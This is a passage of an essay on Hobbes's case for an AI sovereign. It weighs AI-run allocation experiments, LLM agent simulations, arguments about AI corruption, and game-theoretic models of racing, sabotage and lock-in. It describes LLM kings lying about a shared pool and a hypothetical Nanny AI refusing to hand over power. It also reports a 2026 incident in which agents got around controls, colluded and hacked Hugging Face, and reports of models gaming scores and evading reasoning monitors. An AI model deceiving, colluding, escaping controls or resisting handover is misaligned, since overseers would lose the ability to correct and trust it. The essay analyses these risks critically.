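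Koster and colleagues (2025) then studied a common-pool resource. In each round the AI divided the resource among the players, who could keep what they received or return some of it. Whatever they returned grew and replenished the supply. The AI learned to be more generous when supplies were plentiful and to temporarily give less to players who had kept too much. It produced a larger and more equally distributed total than the simpler rules the researchers tried. The researchers then wrote a rule that imitated the AI but was easier to explain, and the players preferred it. This suggests that people care about understanding the rules they live under as well as about the results.

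Kevin McKee and colleagues (2023) had groups of 16 people play a game in which each player could pay to benefit everyone connected to them. An AI recommended which connections to make or break, but it could not fine anyone. By the end, 77.7% of players were cooperating in the groups with the AI (208 people in 13 groups), compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections never changed (176 people in 11 groups).

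Earlier methods had isolated players who didn't cooperate, but the AI moved them into small neighbourhoods of people who did, which encouraged them to cooperate too. A sovereign that knew its subjects this well might be able to punish much less than Hobbes expected. It might also have to decide whom people live and work with, which most would find more intrusive than a fine.

In all three studies, the AI raised cooperation or won support while holding far less power than a sovereign. Players played for small sums of money over a short period and could stop whenever they liked. The researchers also kept final authority over the AI, since they chose its goal, tested it first and could have switched it off. The results therefore apply to an AI adviser or administrator under human government at least as well as to an AI sovereign.

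### Simulated societies

Researchers have also built societies out of language models, the systems behind chatbots, with no human players. An early example, *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), put nine GPT-3.5 agents in a world with scarce food and land. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land and needed 1 unit of food a day. Every day it could farm, trade, rob another agent or give something away, though no agent ever gave anything away. An agent facing a robber could fight back or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its superior and was supposed to protect it.

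In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent ended up under a single ruler, which took 21 days in one run. Across 85 pooled runs, including many with altered settings, robbery fell from 39% of all actions before there was a single ruler to under 4% afterwards. Farming rose from 48% to 74%, and trade from 13% to 23%.

Four runs are a small sample. Even if only half of all such societies ended under one ruler, four in a row would do so once in 16 attempts. The pooled runs add evidence, but the simulation's rules made the outcome likely from the start. Concession was permanent, and an agent that yielded took its subordinates with it, so the number of independent agents could fall but never rise. Eight concessions were enough to leave one ruler. Unlike the programs in Long's thesis, which voted for a sovereign, these agents submitted one by one after losing fights.

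The rules also account for part of the peace. Subordinates couldn't resist their superior, so resisted robberies were bound to become rarer. Dai and colleagues told the agents that they cared about glory and wanted to avoid a violent death, motives taken from Hobbes. When the researchers restricted the model to its most likely responses, which they regarded as more rational behaviour, the agents only robbed and fought back, and they took longer to converge on a ruler or never did. The simulation shows that Hobbes's story can be made into a consistent set of rules, but it provides little evidence about whether people would follow it.

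In later work, the outcome depended heavily on the model. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models a version of the 2006 two-community experiment, with seven agents and 15 rounds. Llama-3.3-70B chose the community with punishment 99.6% of the time and contributed 18.7 tokens out of 20, about as much as the human players. But o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through problems before it answers, chose that community only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. The most cooperative models hardly punished. Llama rewarded about 17 times as often as it punished, whereas people had punished more often than they rewarded.

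In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), giving language models the option to punish did not raise cooperation at any model size tested. Agents that lost money through punishment showed almost no tendency to retaliate in the next round. Simulations like these can't replace experiments with people, because the agents don't respond to punishment as people do.

Experiments are more informative about how an AI might behave with power over others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapted an experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, in which human players shared a pool of money and one of them sometimes acted as a "king", who moved last and could take everything that was left. Human kings took an average of $18.16 when the money began as common property, but $0.63 when each player had started with private money and chosen to contribute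 it. The payoffs were otherwise the same, so people's restraint depended on whose money they thought it was.

In Borah's version, four agents running on the same model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. The money they leave doubles after each round, up to the original $120, so they can take half of a full pool every round without reducing it. In some runs all four are equal. In others, one is either a "boss", who moves last but has the same $30 limit as the rest, or a king with no limit. A final setup lets the king lie to the others about the size of the pool. The table gives the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for six of the eleven models tested.

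| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only five runs, but the pattern is strong. Across all eleven models, putting one agent in a stronger position reduced survival by 65% on average. Among the six models in the table, kings that could lie about the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds. Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two models and got nearly the same results, so these two were not just playing a greedy king.

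Most of these kings did badly even for themselves. With $60 left in the pool, a king that took all of it earned 20 units in that round, while one that took nothing earned 15 and preserved the pool for later rounds. A selfish king that planned ahead would have waited until the end to take everything. GPT-4o did much the same, taking little until the last round. Nearly all the models that ruined the pool could work out the better strategy when Borah asked them about it separately. GPT-4o-mini answered every question about sustainable harvests correctly, yet as king it took 96% of what was left and usually destroyed the pool in the first round.

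Borah's study counts against the hope that a ruler who understands a shared resource will look after it. It doesn't test whether an enforcer prevents overuse, because its kings had no power to punish. Supporters of an AI sovereign could also reply that nobody designed these models to rule, and that Borah rewarded each agent for its own earnings.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents run a fishery, write its rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules can fine an agent for taking too many fish, move resources between agents or expel a member. In the hardest case, fishing alone can't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would save the group by removing someone, but they voiced ethical concerns throughout and almost always voted those laws down. A sovereign could have imposed such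 a law without a vote, which might have saved the rest of the group by sacrificing a member it chose.

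## What the argument assumes about the AI's values and incorruptibility

A sovereign with the power to sacrifice some of its subjects needs to have the right aims and keep them. The fourth premise of the modern argument, that an AI could lack the faults of human rulers, therefore combines the claims that the AI would be benevolent, impartial, incorruptible and competent. An impartial ruler gives no person, group or state special weight. An incorruptible ruler keeps the same aims when it gains power, comes under pressure or is modified. A competent ruler understands the world well enough to achieve its aims.

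In *Leviathan*, Hobbes says the sovereign must provide for the people's safety, which includes both bare survival and "all other contentments of life" that people can lawfully earn without endangering the state. The sovereign answers for this only to God. A devout king might fear God's judgement, but an AI sovereign would have to be benevolent without answering to anyone. Republican critics think it would wrong the people it ruled even if it were benevolent.

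### Having one property without another

Suppose an AI ruler's only goal is to generate as much electricity as possible. It would be impartial between people because it would be indifferent to all of them. It would flood a valley whenever a dam there would produce enough power, and it would give a president's house no more protection than a beggar's.

Another AI might wish everyone well but count its makers' compatriots double. If it had one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients, a compatriot and a foreigner, it would always save the compatriot. It might still treat foreigners better than their own governments do, but other countries would have a reason to resist it or to build a rival that favoured them.

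An AI ruler can also be impartial, competent and incorruptible without being benevolent. Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, repeats Bostrom's example of an AI that is given the goal "make us happy" and puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of people's brains. This AI could be impartial, because everyone gets the same electrodes, and competent, because it achieves its goal. It could also be incorruptible, which would make things worse, since nobody could persuade or bribe it to stop. Its makers wanted it to promote people's good, but the goal they gave it covers only part of that.

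Good aims don't guarantee competence either. A kind and honest ruler that overestimated how much grain a region could grow might cause a famine. Its subjects would struggle to tell whether it was mistaken or malicious, especially if they had accepted that it understood farming far better than they did.

Greater intelligence might not bring the other properties with it, though some people expect it to. One reader who commented on Goertzel's article about the AI Nanny argued that beyond the human level, AI becomes friendlier as it becomes more intelligent, because anything else would be stupid. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", by contrast, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. If it is right, the designers of an AI sovereign could not get benevolence simply by making the AI more intelligent. But the thesis is about what is possible, so it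 does not show that a highly intelligent AI would probably be unfriendly.

### Three impartial ways to share a river

An impartial ruler needs a standard for what to weigh equally. Suppose three countries share a river that supplies 90 units of water a year. Country A has 60 million people, B has 20 million and C has 10 million. C built its farms and factories first and now uses 45 units, while B uses 27 and A uses 18. An AI sovereign could divide the water by giving equal weight to each person, each state, or each unit of water already in use.

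| Equal weight to | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| States | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Existing claims | 18 | 27 | 45 |

None of these rules favours a country because of its name, its religion or its friendship with the ruler. Yet C gets four and a half times as much water when existing claims count equally as it does when persons count equally. Someone in C gets six times as much as someone in A if states count equally, and fifteen times as much if existing claims do.

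Even if the AI measured the river perfectly, it would still not know which rule to use. A vote would not settle the question, because somebody would first have to decide whether each person or each country gets a vote. Country A has two-thirds of the population, so its people could impose equal weight to persons if everyone had a vote. Equal shares for states would beat both alternatives by two votes to one if each country had a single vote.

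The designers therefore have to choose a standard or leave the choice to the AI. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition partly makes this choice in advance, because it counts the wishes of individual people and not those of states. Google DeepMind's researchers also made this choice when they trained an AI to divide money in a way that would win votes from players, who had one vote each.

Hobbes thought that a judge should gain nothing from either side's victory. An AI could meet that condition and still look biased to the losers. People in C might see equal shares per person as confiscating water they had used for generations, while people in A might see honoring existing claims as rewarding whoever got there first. Each side could accept that the AI had no interest in the result and still think that its designers had decided the case in advance.

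### A ruler that does not need its subjects

In *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, Hobbes wrote that anyone who holds public power also has private interests, and usually puts them ahead of the public interest when the two conflict. He therefore favored monarchy, where he thought they would seldom conflict. In a monarchy, "the private interest is the same with the public", because a king depends on his subjects for his wealth and security. A corrupt member of an assembly, by contrast, can often gain more from treachery or civil war than from his country's prosperity.

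A greedy king has a reason not to ruin his subjects, but his interest is still far from the same as theirs. Suppose they produce 100(1 − t) units when he taxes them at a rate of t, so that he collects 100t(1 − t). If he takes everything, they produce nothing and he gets nothing. He collects the most at a tax rate of one half, which brings him 25 units and leaves his subjects 25, compared with the 100 they would have had without the tax.

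A monarch's self-interest also protects his subjects as a group, but not each individual. Hobbes admitted that a monarch may take everything a subject owns to enrich a favourite or flatterer, and called this a great and inevitable drawback. But he argued that assemblies can do the same, and that their members have more favourites and relatives to enrich.

Now suppose the ruler is a selfish AI whose own factories produce 1,000 units. The best tax would still bring in 25 units, but this would add only 2.5% to its income. If machines on its subjects' land could produce 30 units, the AI would gain more by removing the people, and Hobbes's argument gives it no reason to keep them alive.

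Designers might try to restore the old dependence by building an AI that needed human workers to run its power stations. The AI would then have a reason to keep those workers healthy, though not necessarily anyone else, and a reason to build robots to replace them. If the workers could bring down the government by walking out, the AI would lack the overwhelming force its supporters want it to have.

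In the same chapter, Hobbes considered a king who gives his throne to a foreigner. He accepted that strangers often undervalue one another, which may lead a foreign ruler to oppress his subjects, but he blamed such oppression on unskilful government. He praised the Romans for giving conquered peoples the name of Romans and seats in the Senate. An AI would be a stranger to everyone, which might make it a fairer judge, but it might also lack the sympathy that restrains some human rulers.

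### Whether power would corrupt an AI

Goertzel blamed corruption by power on human psychology, so he did not fear that his AI Nanny would turn into a dictator. He argued that humans are not built to pursue a fixed set of goals rationally. He saw no reason why an AI built to do so would become selfish or greedy, or replace its goals with others.

A human ruler may begin with good intentions and come to enjoy being obeyed. An AI need not have a desire for status that power could awaken, so the argument has a reasonable answer to this kind of corruption. But language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may pick up human habits that nobody meant to give them.

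But an AI could also misuse power without any change in its aims. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would probably seek to protect themselves and acquire resources, because both help with many goals. Muehlhauser and Bostrom, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, give the example of a superintelligent machine that only wants to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. More computers would help it find a proof, so it would want to take resources that people depend on, such as the world's power stations, even though its goal had not changed. Bostrom adds that such a machine might see humans as a threat to itself or to its goals.

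Goertzel replied that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to an AI competing for survival with others of roughly equal intelligence and power. The Nanny would have no such competitors, because it would be stronger than any human and would prevent anyone from building a rival.

This reply is only partly convincing. An AI without rivals has less need to defend itself, but it may still seek more resources for its work, as the mathematical machine does. The Nanny would have plenty of work, since Goertzel wanted it to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. He also made maintaining its superior power one of its goals, so it would not have to discover that power is useful. And he wanted it to calculate which actions best achieve its goals, and Omohundro's argument applies most directly to that sort of AI.

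The Nanny might not hand over power after 200 years as promised if it weighs leaving against the good it could do by staying. Suppose it gives a value of 50 to leaving on time and a value of 1 to each extra year in which it does more good than its successor would. If it expects to do better than its successor for the next 60 years, it will stay. Its designers could prevent this by giving the handover overwhelming weight, but they would have to do the same for every limit they cared about. They would also have to ensure that the Nanny understood "handover" as they did, and didn't install an obedient copy of itself.

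Hobbes thought that a state needs an "artificial eternity of life", so that it does not collapse whenever a ruler dies, and that the present sovereign must therefore choose the next one. An AI does not die of old age, but each major change to its software is a kind of succession. If the AI controls these changes, it can pass on its aims, including any faults in them. If somebody else controls them, that person can corrupt the AI and, in Hobbes's terms, has a better claim than the AI to be called sovereign.

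The makers could also keep a secret override that made the Nanny obey them alone. Goertzel thought they would have good reason not to, because people who suspected an override might capture and torture them for the password. He added that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the risk. The threat of torture is a weak safeguard, since developers with a working override could order the Nanny to protect them. An AI that loyally served such people would be incorruptible in one sense, but it would still carry out the orders of corrupt people.

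### How much easier a Nanny would be to build

Goertzel's case depends on a limited Nanny being much easier to build than a fully friendly superintelligence. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would need most of what a fully friendly AI needs.

His list of instructions supports their objection. The Nanny must avoid actions whose results a strong majority would oppose, so it has to predict what billions of people would think about outcomes they have never considered. It must help to abolish involuntary death, but presumably not by keeping unconscious bodies alive for ever, so it has to understand why people want to live. A mistake in either judgement could be disastrous even if the Nanny never became much more intelligent.

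Goertzel's Nanny would have a strong inhibition against rapidly redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent. This avoids the problem of ensuring that an AI keeps its goals through such a change, which he thought extremely difficult. Its makers would still have to describe the right goals, get the AI to adopt them, and find out whether it had.

He also assumed that programmers would write the AI's goals explicitly. He admitted that turning an AI into a Nanny might be harder if its makers had only a weak understanding of how it worked, as they might with a close imitation of the human brain. Today's leading systems are closer to this harder case than to the one he expected, because developers train large neural networks by rewarding good results and cannot look up a model's goals in its code. His claim that a Nanny is much easier to build therefore looks weaker now than it did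 in 2011.

Goertzel said that people should get a feel for the Nanny before giving it too much power. That is sensible, but a trial shows only how an AI behaves when its makers can still stop it. An AI that wanted power for its own purposes would have every reason to behave well until it had enough.

### What AI systems did in 2026

No AI has held supreme power, but in July 2026 a group of AI agents gained far more access than their maker, OpenAI, had intended. The company was testing its models' ability to break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, without human direction, got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

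In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help one another.

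As Goertzel would have predicted, the agents' behavior does not look like a human lust for power. They were trying to get a better score on a test. But OpenAI found that some of them stopped working on their own tasks and pursued access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. This fits what Omohundro and Bostrom expected. It also weakens Goertzel's reply to Omohundro, because the agents were mostly cooperating and did not need a rival to seek more power.

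The circumstances were unusual, though, because the agents were running with reduced safeguards and some of their tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI also found that training had reinforced similar cheating in the model that did most of the damage, so a more carefully trained model might have behaved better. The incident still shows that an AI can recognise that an action is wrong and do it anyway, but it does not show that every capable AI will seek power.

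The agents' aims did not withstand pressure from other agents either. OpenAI listed four kinds of misalignment behind the incident: agents adopted one another's goals, cheated for reward, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, and communicated without authorisation. One agent recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then set it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead.

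Hobbes preferred a monarch to an assembly partly because a monarch "cannot disagree with himself". An AI sovereign that ran as thousands of copies might lack this advantage. OpenAI's agents divided up work and often followed one another's instructions, but they also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause.

They were skilful enough to break into a company, but they misunderstood the test. Many had found the correct answer days earlier but continued the attack because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had obtained it. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve their scores. A sovereign that misunderstood its instructions could likewise do enormous harm without achieving its own goal.

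OpenAI's staff had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but those who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant it was. On 20 July, a week after the main intrusion, the company linked the attack to its agents. In September, it published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

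Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates the expected harm from known misalignment in its models as low. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. If they did, it thinks it "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm would be averted.

These ratings apply to models that people monitor and restrict. Nobody could do the same to a sovereign, so a low risk under Anthropic's controls does not imply a low risk without them. Anyone choosing an AI ruler would also need to consider Anthropic's warnings that a model's behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

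Outside checks on such claims are still limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's reasoning for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. People choosing a sovereign would need reviewers who could examine the evidence themselves and publish without the developer's permission.

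Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports tests by the security company Gray Swan of how often AI models try to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some developers have evidently learned to make this kind of cheating rare. But an AI ruler that made 1,000 similar decisions a day and cheated in 0.8% of them would still cheat eight times a day.

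GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the lowest rate, is also hard to test. In a summary quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. These findings make good test results less reassuring, though they don't prove that the model behaves well only when it detects a test.

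IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous …* relays more serious claims from the news site Axios. More than two dozen sources told Axios that some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. These claims are hard to check from outside, but if they are accurate, a developer might not be able to tell whether an AI was benevolent by asking it to explain itself.

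A model that never cheated could still be biased. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan's tests also cover ideological bias. But a model that treats the left and the right alike might not be fair to three countries that share a river.

### Weighing the gamble

Suppose an AI sovereign would have bad goals with probability q. The alternative is a moratorium, an international agreement not to build AI that powerful, which would succeed without an AI sovereign with probability m. Even if q is greater than m, the sovereign may still be worth the risk, because q is its chance of failure while m is the moratorium's chance of success.

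If q is 0.3 and m is 0.2, the rule rejects the sovereign, even though it has a 70% chance of success and the moratorium only 20%. The sovereign is the better choice whenever 1 − q is greater than m, if these are the only two options, their successes are equally good, and their failures are equally bad.

| q | m | Verdict if q is compared with m | Sovereign succeeds | Moratorium succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
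| 0.3 | 0.2 | Moratorium | 70% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | Sovereign | 40% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Moratorium | 20% | 30% |

Someone applying the mistaken rule can therefore err in either direction, rejecting a promising sovereign in the first row and accepting a poor one in the second.

The sovereign needs all four properties, so bad goals are only part of the risk. If each property has a 90% chance of holding when the others do, all four hold only about 66% of the time. To reduce the total risk to 5%, each would need an almost 99% chance. Some failures would be milder than others, though, and a ruler that slightly favoured its makers' country would be much better than one that cared about nobody.

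Lock-in, the inability to reverse a mistake, makes a bad sovereign worse than a failed moratorium. If a moratorium collapses, governments may be able to negotiate another or find some other protection, but nobody could remove a bad sovereign. Let f be the probability that things still turn out well after a moratorium fails. The chance of a good outcome from trying the moratorium is then m + (1 − m)f. If m is 0.2, this exceeds the sovereign's 0.7 when f is more than 0.625.

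If people could still build the same sovereign after the moratorium failed, f would be 0.7 and the total would be 0.76. Trying the moratorium first would then be better, even though it would probably fail. But a moratorium might fail because somebody secretly built a dangerous AI, and people might then be unable to build the sovereign. In that case f could be far below 0.625, and the sovereign would be the better choice again.

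A bad sovereign could also be worse than extinction if it kept people alive and miserable. Suppose life without a sovereign has a value of 0, life under a good sovereign 1, and life under a bad one −10. Installing a sovereign is then worth the risk only if q, the probability that it turns out bad, is below about 9%.

Waiting has value if research can make a later attempt safer. Suppose more work on alignment would cut q from 0.3 to 0.1, but a catastrophe happens in the meantime with probability d. Waiting then succeeds with probability 0.9(1 − d), which is better than the 0.7 from acting now if d is below about 22%. If the research would cut q only to 0.25, d must be below about 7%. People who agree about how dangerous AI is now may therefore still disagree about delay, because they disagree about how fast research will progress or how dangerous the world would be without a sovereign.

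Agar argues that slowing AI progress would be a mistake because that progress will itself provide the means of controlling a superintelligence. He thinks people can reasonably expect to solve the control problem, much as they can expect better batteries for electric cars, because they know roughly where the solution will come from. He contrasts this with bringing a live Tyrannosaurus back from the past, for which no existing technology offers a starting point.

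Agar also expects AI systems to become capable agents gradually, and he thinks this slow development gives humans ample protection. His example of an early, clumsy agent is Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not have planned a trip to a city it named. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him, because a serious failure appeared in systems that were far from able to rule the world. But OpenAI had warning signs for weeks and did not understand them in time.

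Even if Agar is right, his argument counts against a pause in AI research more than against waiting to create a sovereign. Researchers could keep building and studying AI systems without giving any of them supreme power. A sovereign would also need to meet a higher standard than the one Agar discusses, since an AI with no wish to exterminate people could still govern them badly.

Goertzel's Nanny would also allow more time for research, but only after it had taken control, which would be too late to make the Nanny itself safe.

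## How an AI sovereign could come to power, and whether its subjects would have authorised it

Even an AI that would govern very well might not be worth installing if that meant fighting a world war. In Part II of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says sovereigns come to power in two ways. People either agree among themselves to submit to a ruler who will protect them, or submit to someone who can destroy them if they refuse. States might likewise agree to obey an AI, or an AI might become strong enough to conquer them.

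### The circularity objection

An AI sovereign could come to power if all states agreed to build one AI, give it command of an overwhelming force, and disarm. Each state would have to trust the others not to hide weapons or build a rival AI in secret. The plan therefore seems to require the cooperation it is meant to produce, since states that trusted one another this much could agree to end the arms race and would have little need for an AI sovereign.

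Critics of Hobbes have long asked how people who cannot cooperate without a sovereign could cooperate to create one. Zenzinger raises this objection in *Critical Notice*, a review of the philosopher Jean Hampton's *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). Hobbes came close to raising the problem himself when he wrote that if a large group could keep the laws of nature with no power over it, all mankind could do the same, and there would be "peace without subjection".

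One reply is that a single agreement may be easier to achieve than permanent compliance. If an arms treaty has a 5% risk of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 50 years is less than 8%. If states needed only five years to install an AI that would enforce peace afterwards, and faced the same yearly risk of collapse, they would have a 77% chance of succeeding. The risk would probably be higher, because giving up all one's weapons is more frightening than limiting them, but it would have to reach about 40% a year to make the AI plan as likely to fail as the treaty. However, a failure halfway through could be much worse than a broken treaty, since some states might already have disarmed.

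Another reply, from Hampton, is that once people have settled on a ruler, submitting is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who holds out faces the combined strength of the ruler and everyone who has submitted, so each person does better by submitting, whatever the others do.

Putting national forces under an AI sovereign works well for ten equally strong states. Once two have done so, the AI is twice as strong as any state that resists alone. It works less well for two nuclear powers. If one disarms and the other keeps its submarines, the AI might be unable to protect the first, which would then have been better off keeping its own missiles. The AI would need overwhelming force of its own before either power could safely submit, and submitting to such an AI would be close to surrendering to a conqueror.

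Agreement could also turn into conquest if only some states took part. Zenzinger doubts that short-sighted people could manage the bargaining Hampton describes, and concludes that more prudent people would have to create the sovereign and then force the rest to submit. Hobbes did not object to such force. In *Part II* he says that a majority's choice of sovereign also binds those who voted against it, and that anyone who refuses to join remains at war with the new state, which may destroy him without injustice.

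### A choice between two AIs

States that agree to have a sovereign may still disagree about which one to have. Suppose states A and B have each built an AI that could keep the peace but would favour its maker. The table gives the value of each outcome to each state.

| | B accepts A's AI | B insists on its own AI |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on its own AI | A gets 8, B gets 4 | Each gets 2 |
| A accepts B's AI | Each gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 8 |

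Both states would rather live under the other's AI than remain rivals, but each would prefer its own. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Hampton thought people choosing a sovereign would be in this position. This problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because neither state gains by breaking an agreement once they have made it.

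They may still fail to reach one. If neither can tell what the other will do, the game has an equilibrium in which each insists on its own AI 75% of the time. They then settle on the same AI only 37.5% of the time, and each gets 3.5 on average, less than the 4 it could have had by giving way at the start.

Hampton suggested that one person could give way in return for a promise that the other will give way next time. A permanent ruler is chosen only once, so the winning state would have to compensate the other immediately. It could instead promise that its AI would treat the other state generously, but nobody could hold the AI to that promise, which is the commitment problem again. Hampton also proposed repeated ballots, in which voters gradually move to whichever candidate looks likely to win. Two states would tie every time, though other countries could break the tie if they had a vote.

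A coin toss would be worth an average of 6 to each state. Unlike the loser of a toss for an indivisible prize, the loser here would have no reason to fight, because it would get 4 by accepting the result and only 2 by refusing. But if A suspected that B's AI would really leave it with 1, it would refuse that AI whatever the coin showed. An AI that favoured neither side might be acceptable to both, but they would have to agree on what counts as fair and be able to check the AI for hidden loyalties. The reply to the circularity objection therefore succeeds only in part, because states would need to trust one another for less time than under a treaty but would also need to trust the machine.

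### Conquest by whoever is ahead

An AI or its makers would not need anyone's agreement to take power if they had what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. Even without a larger army, they could have such a lead if they were able to find every enemy submarine, shoot down every missile, or disable a country's power stations in an hour.

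The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States might have such a lead in 1945. In his essay that year, *The Bomb and Civilization*, he proposed that Americans use their temporary monopoly on atomic bombs to insist that other countries disarm. A country could keep its arms only if it joined a close military alliance with the United States and shared its military secrets. Russell thought one or two wars might be necessary, but that they would be short and America would win. A new League of Nations under American leadership could then secure world peace.

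The United States did not try this, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. From then on, trying it would have risked nuclear retaliation. Russell's plan depended on acting before rivals caught up, as a plan to conquer the world with AI would. It also relied on the belief that a war to end wars would be brief, which nobody could have known in advance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, use "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. They contrast it with a lesser dominance, which lets a state subdue its rivals in many ways but not prevent nuclear retaliation. They think AI could lead to a monopoly if it took over AI research. In their example, 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade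 of development would take a year.

A state that conquered the world with an obedient AI would be the sovereign. The AI would become sovereign only if the state handed over power or lost control of the AI. Handing over power seems unlikely, since the victors would just have taken great risks to win it, and Hobbes thought people naturally love "dominion over others". If the state lost control, the sovereign would be an AI whose developers had failed to make it do what they wanted, so there would be little reason to expect it to be benevolent.

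### Racing and sabotage

Competition for such a lead can also make the winning AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

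Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader's level of care is s, the other team can win only if its own level of care is below s − d. It will do this if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), the value it puts on letting the leader win. The leader can therefore raise its level of care to d/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

| Leader's advantage (d) | Enmity (e) | Leader's care | Chance of disaster |
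|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If neither team knows either capability, both choose a care level of 0.5, and the chance of an AI disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's care equals the gap between the teams, which averages 1/3, and the chance of disaster rises to 67%. An inspector who published each side's progress might therefore help to prevent a war caused by bluffing while making an AI disaster more likely. The model assumes that the first team wins everything and that care always slows a team down. Careful work sometimes saves time, so the real danger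 could be smaller.

Rivals might also stop the leader instead of trying to overtake it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state would be in danger whether its rival controlled a superintelligence or lost control of it, so the state would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. It might start by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly damage the AI's training, then openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

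If they are right, an attempt to impose an AI sovereign would probably fail. But the threat of sabotage might not deter a state from trying. Suppose a state values its present position at 5, world dominance at 10, and the loss of its AI project at 4. A bid for dominance is worth making if the chance of escaping sabotage is greater than one in six, so rivals would have to be able to stop more than five bids in six to deter it. If sabotage led to a war that left the state with nothing, rivals would have to be able to stop only just over half, but each act of sabotage would be far more dangerous for everyone.

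Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that the standoff would be stable. States would have to be able to observe and damage one another's projects, which is easier while advanced AI requires many thousands of specialised chips. Security would have to keep terrorists from stealing the AI without keeping rival governments out. They rate the risk of war as high both in this standoff and in an American project to gain control over AI worldwide. They prefer an international agreement to build the means of halting AI development, but this would need much of the trust that is missing according to the circularity objection.

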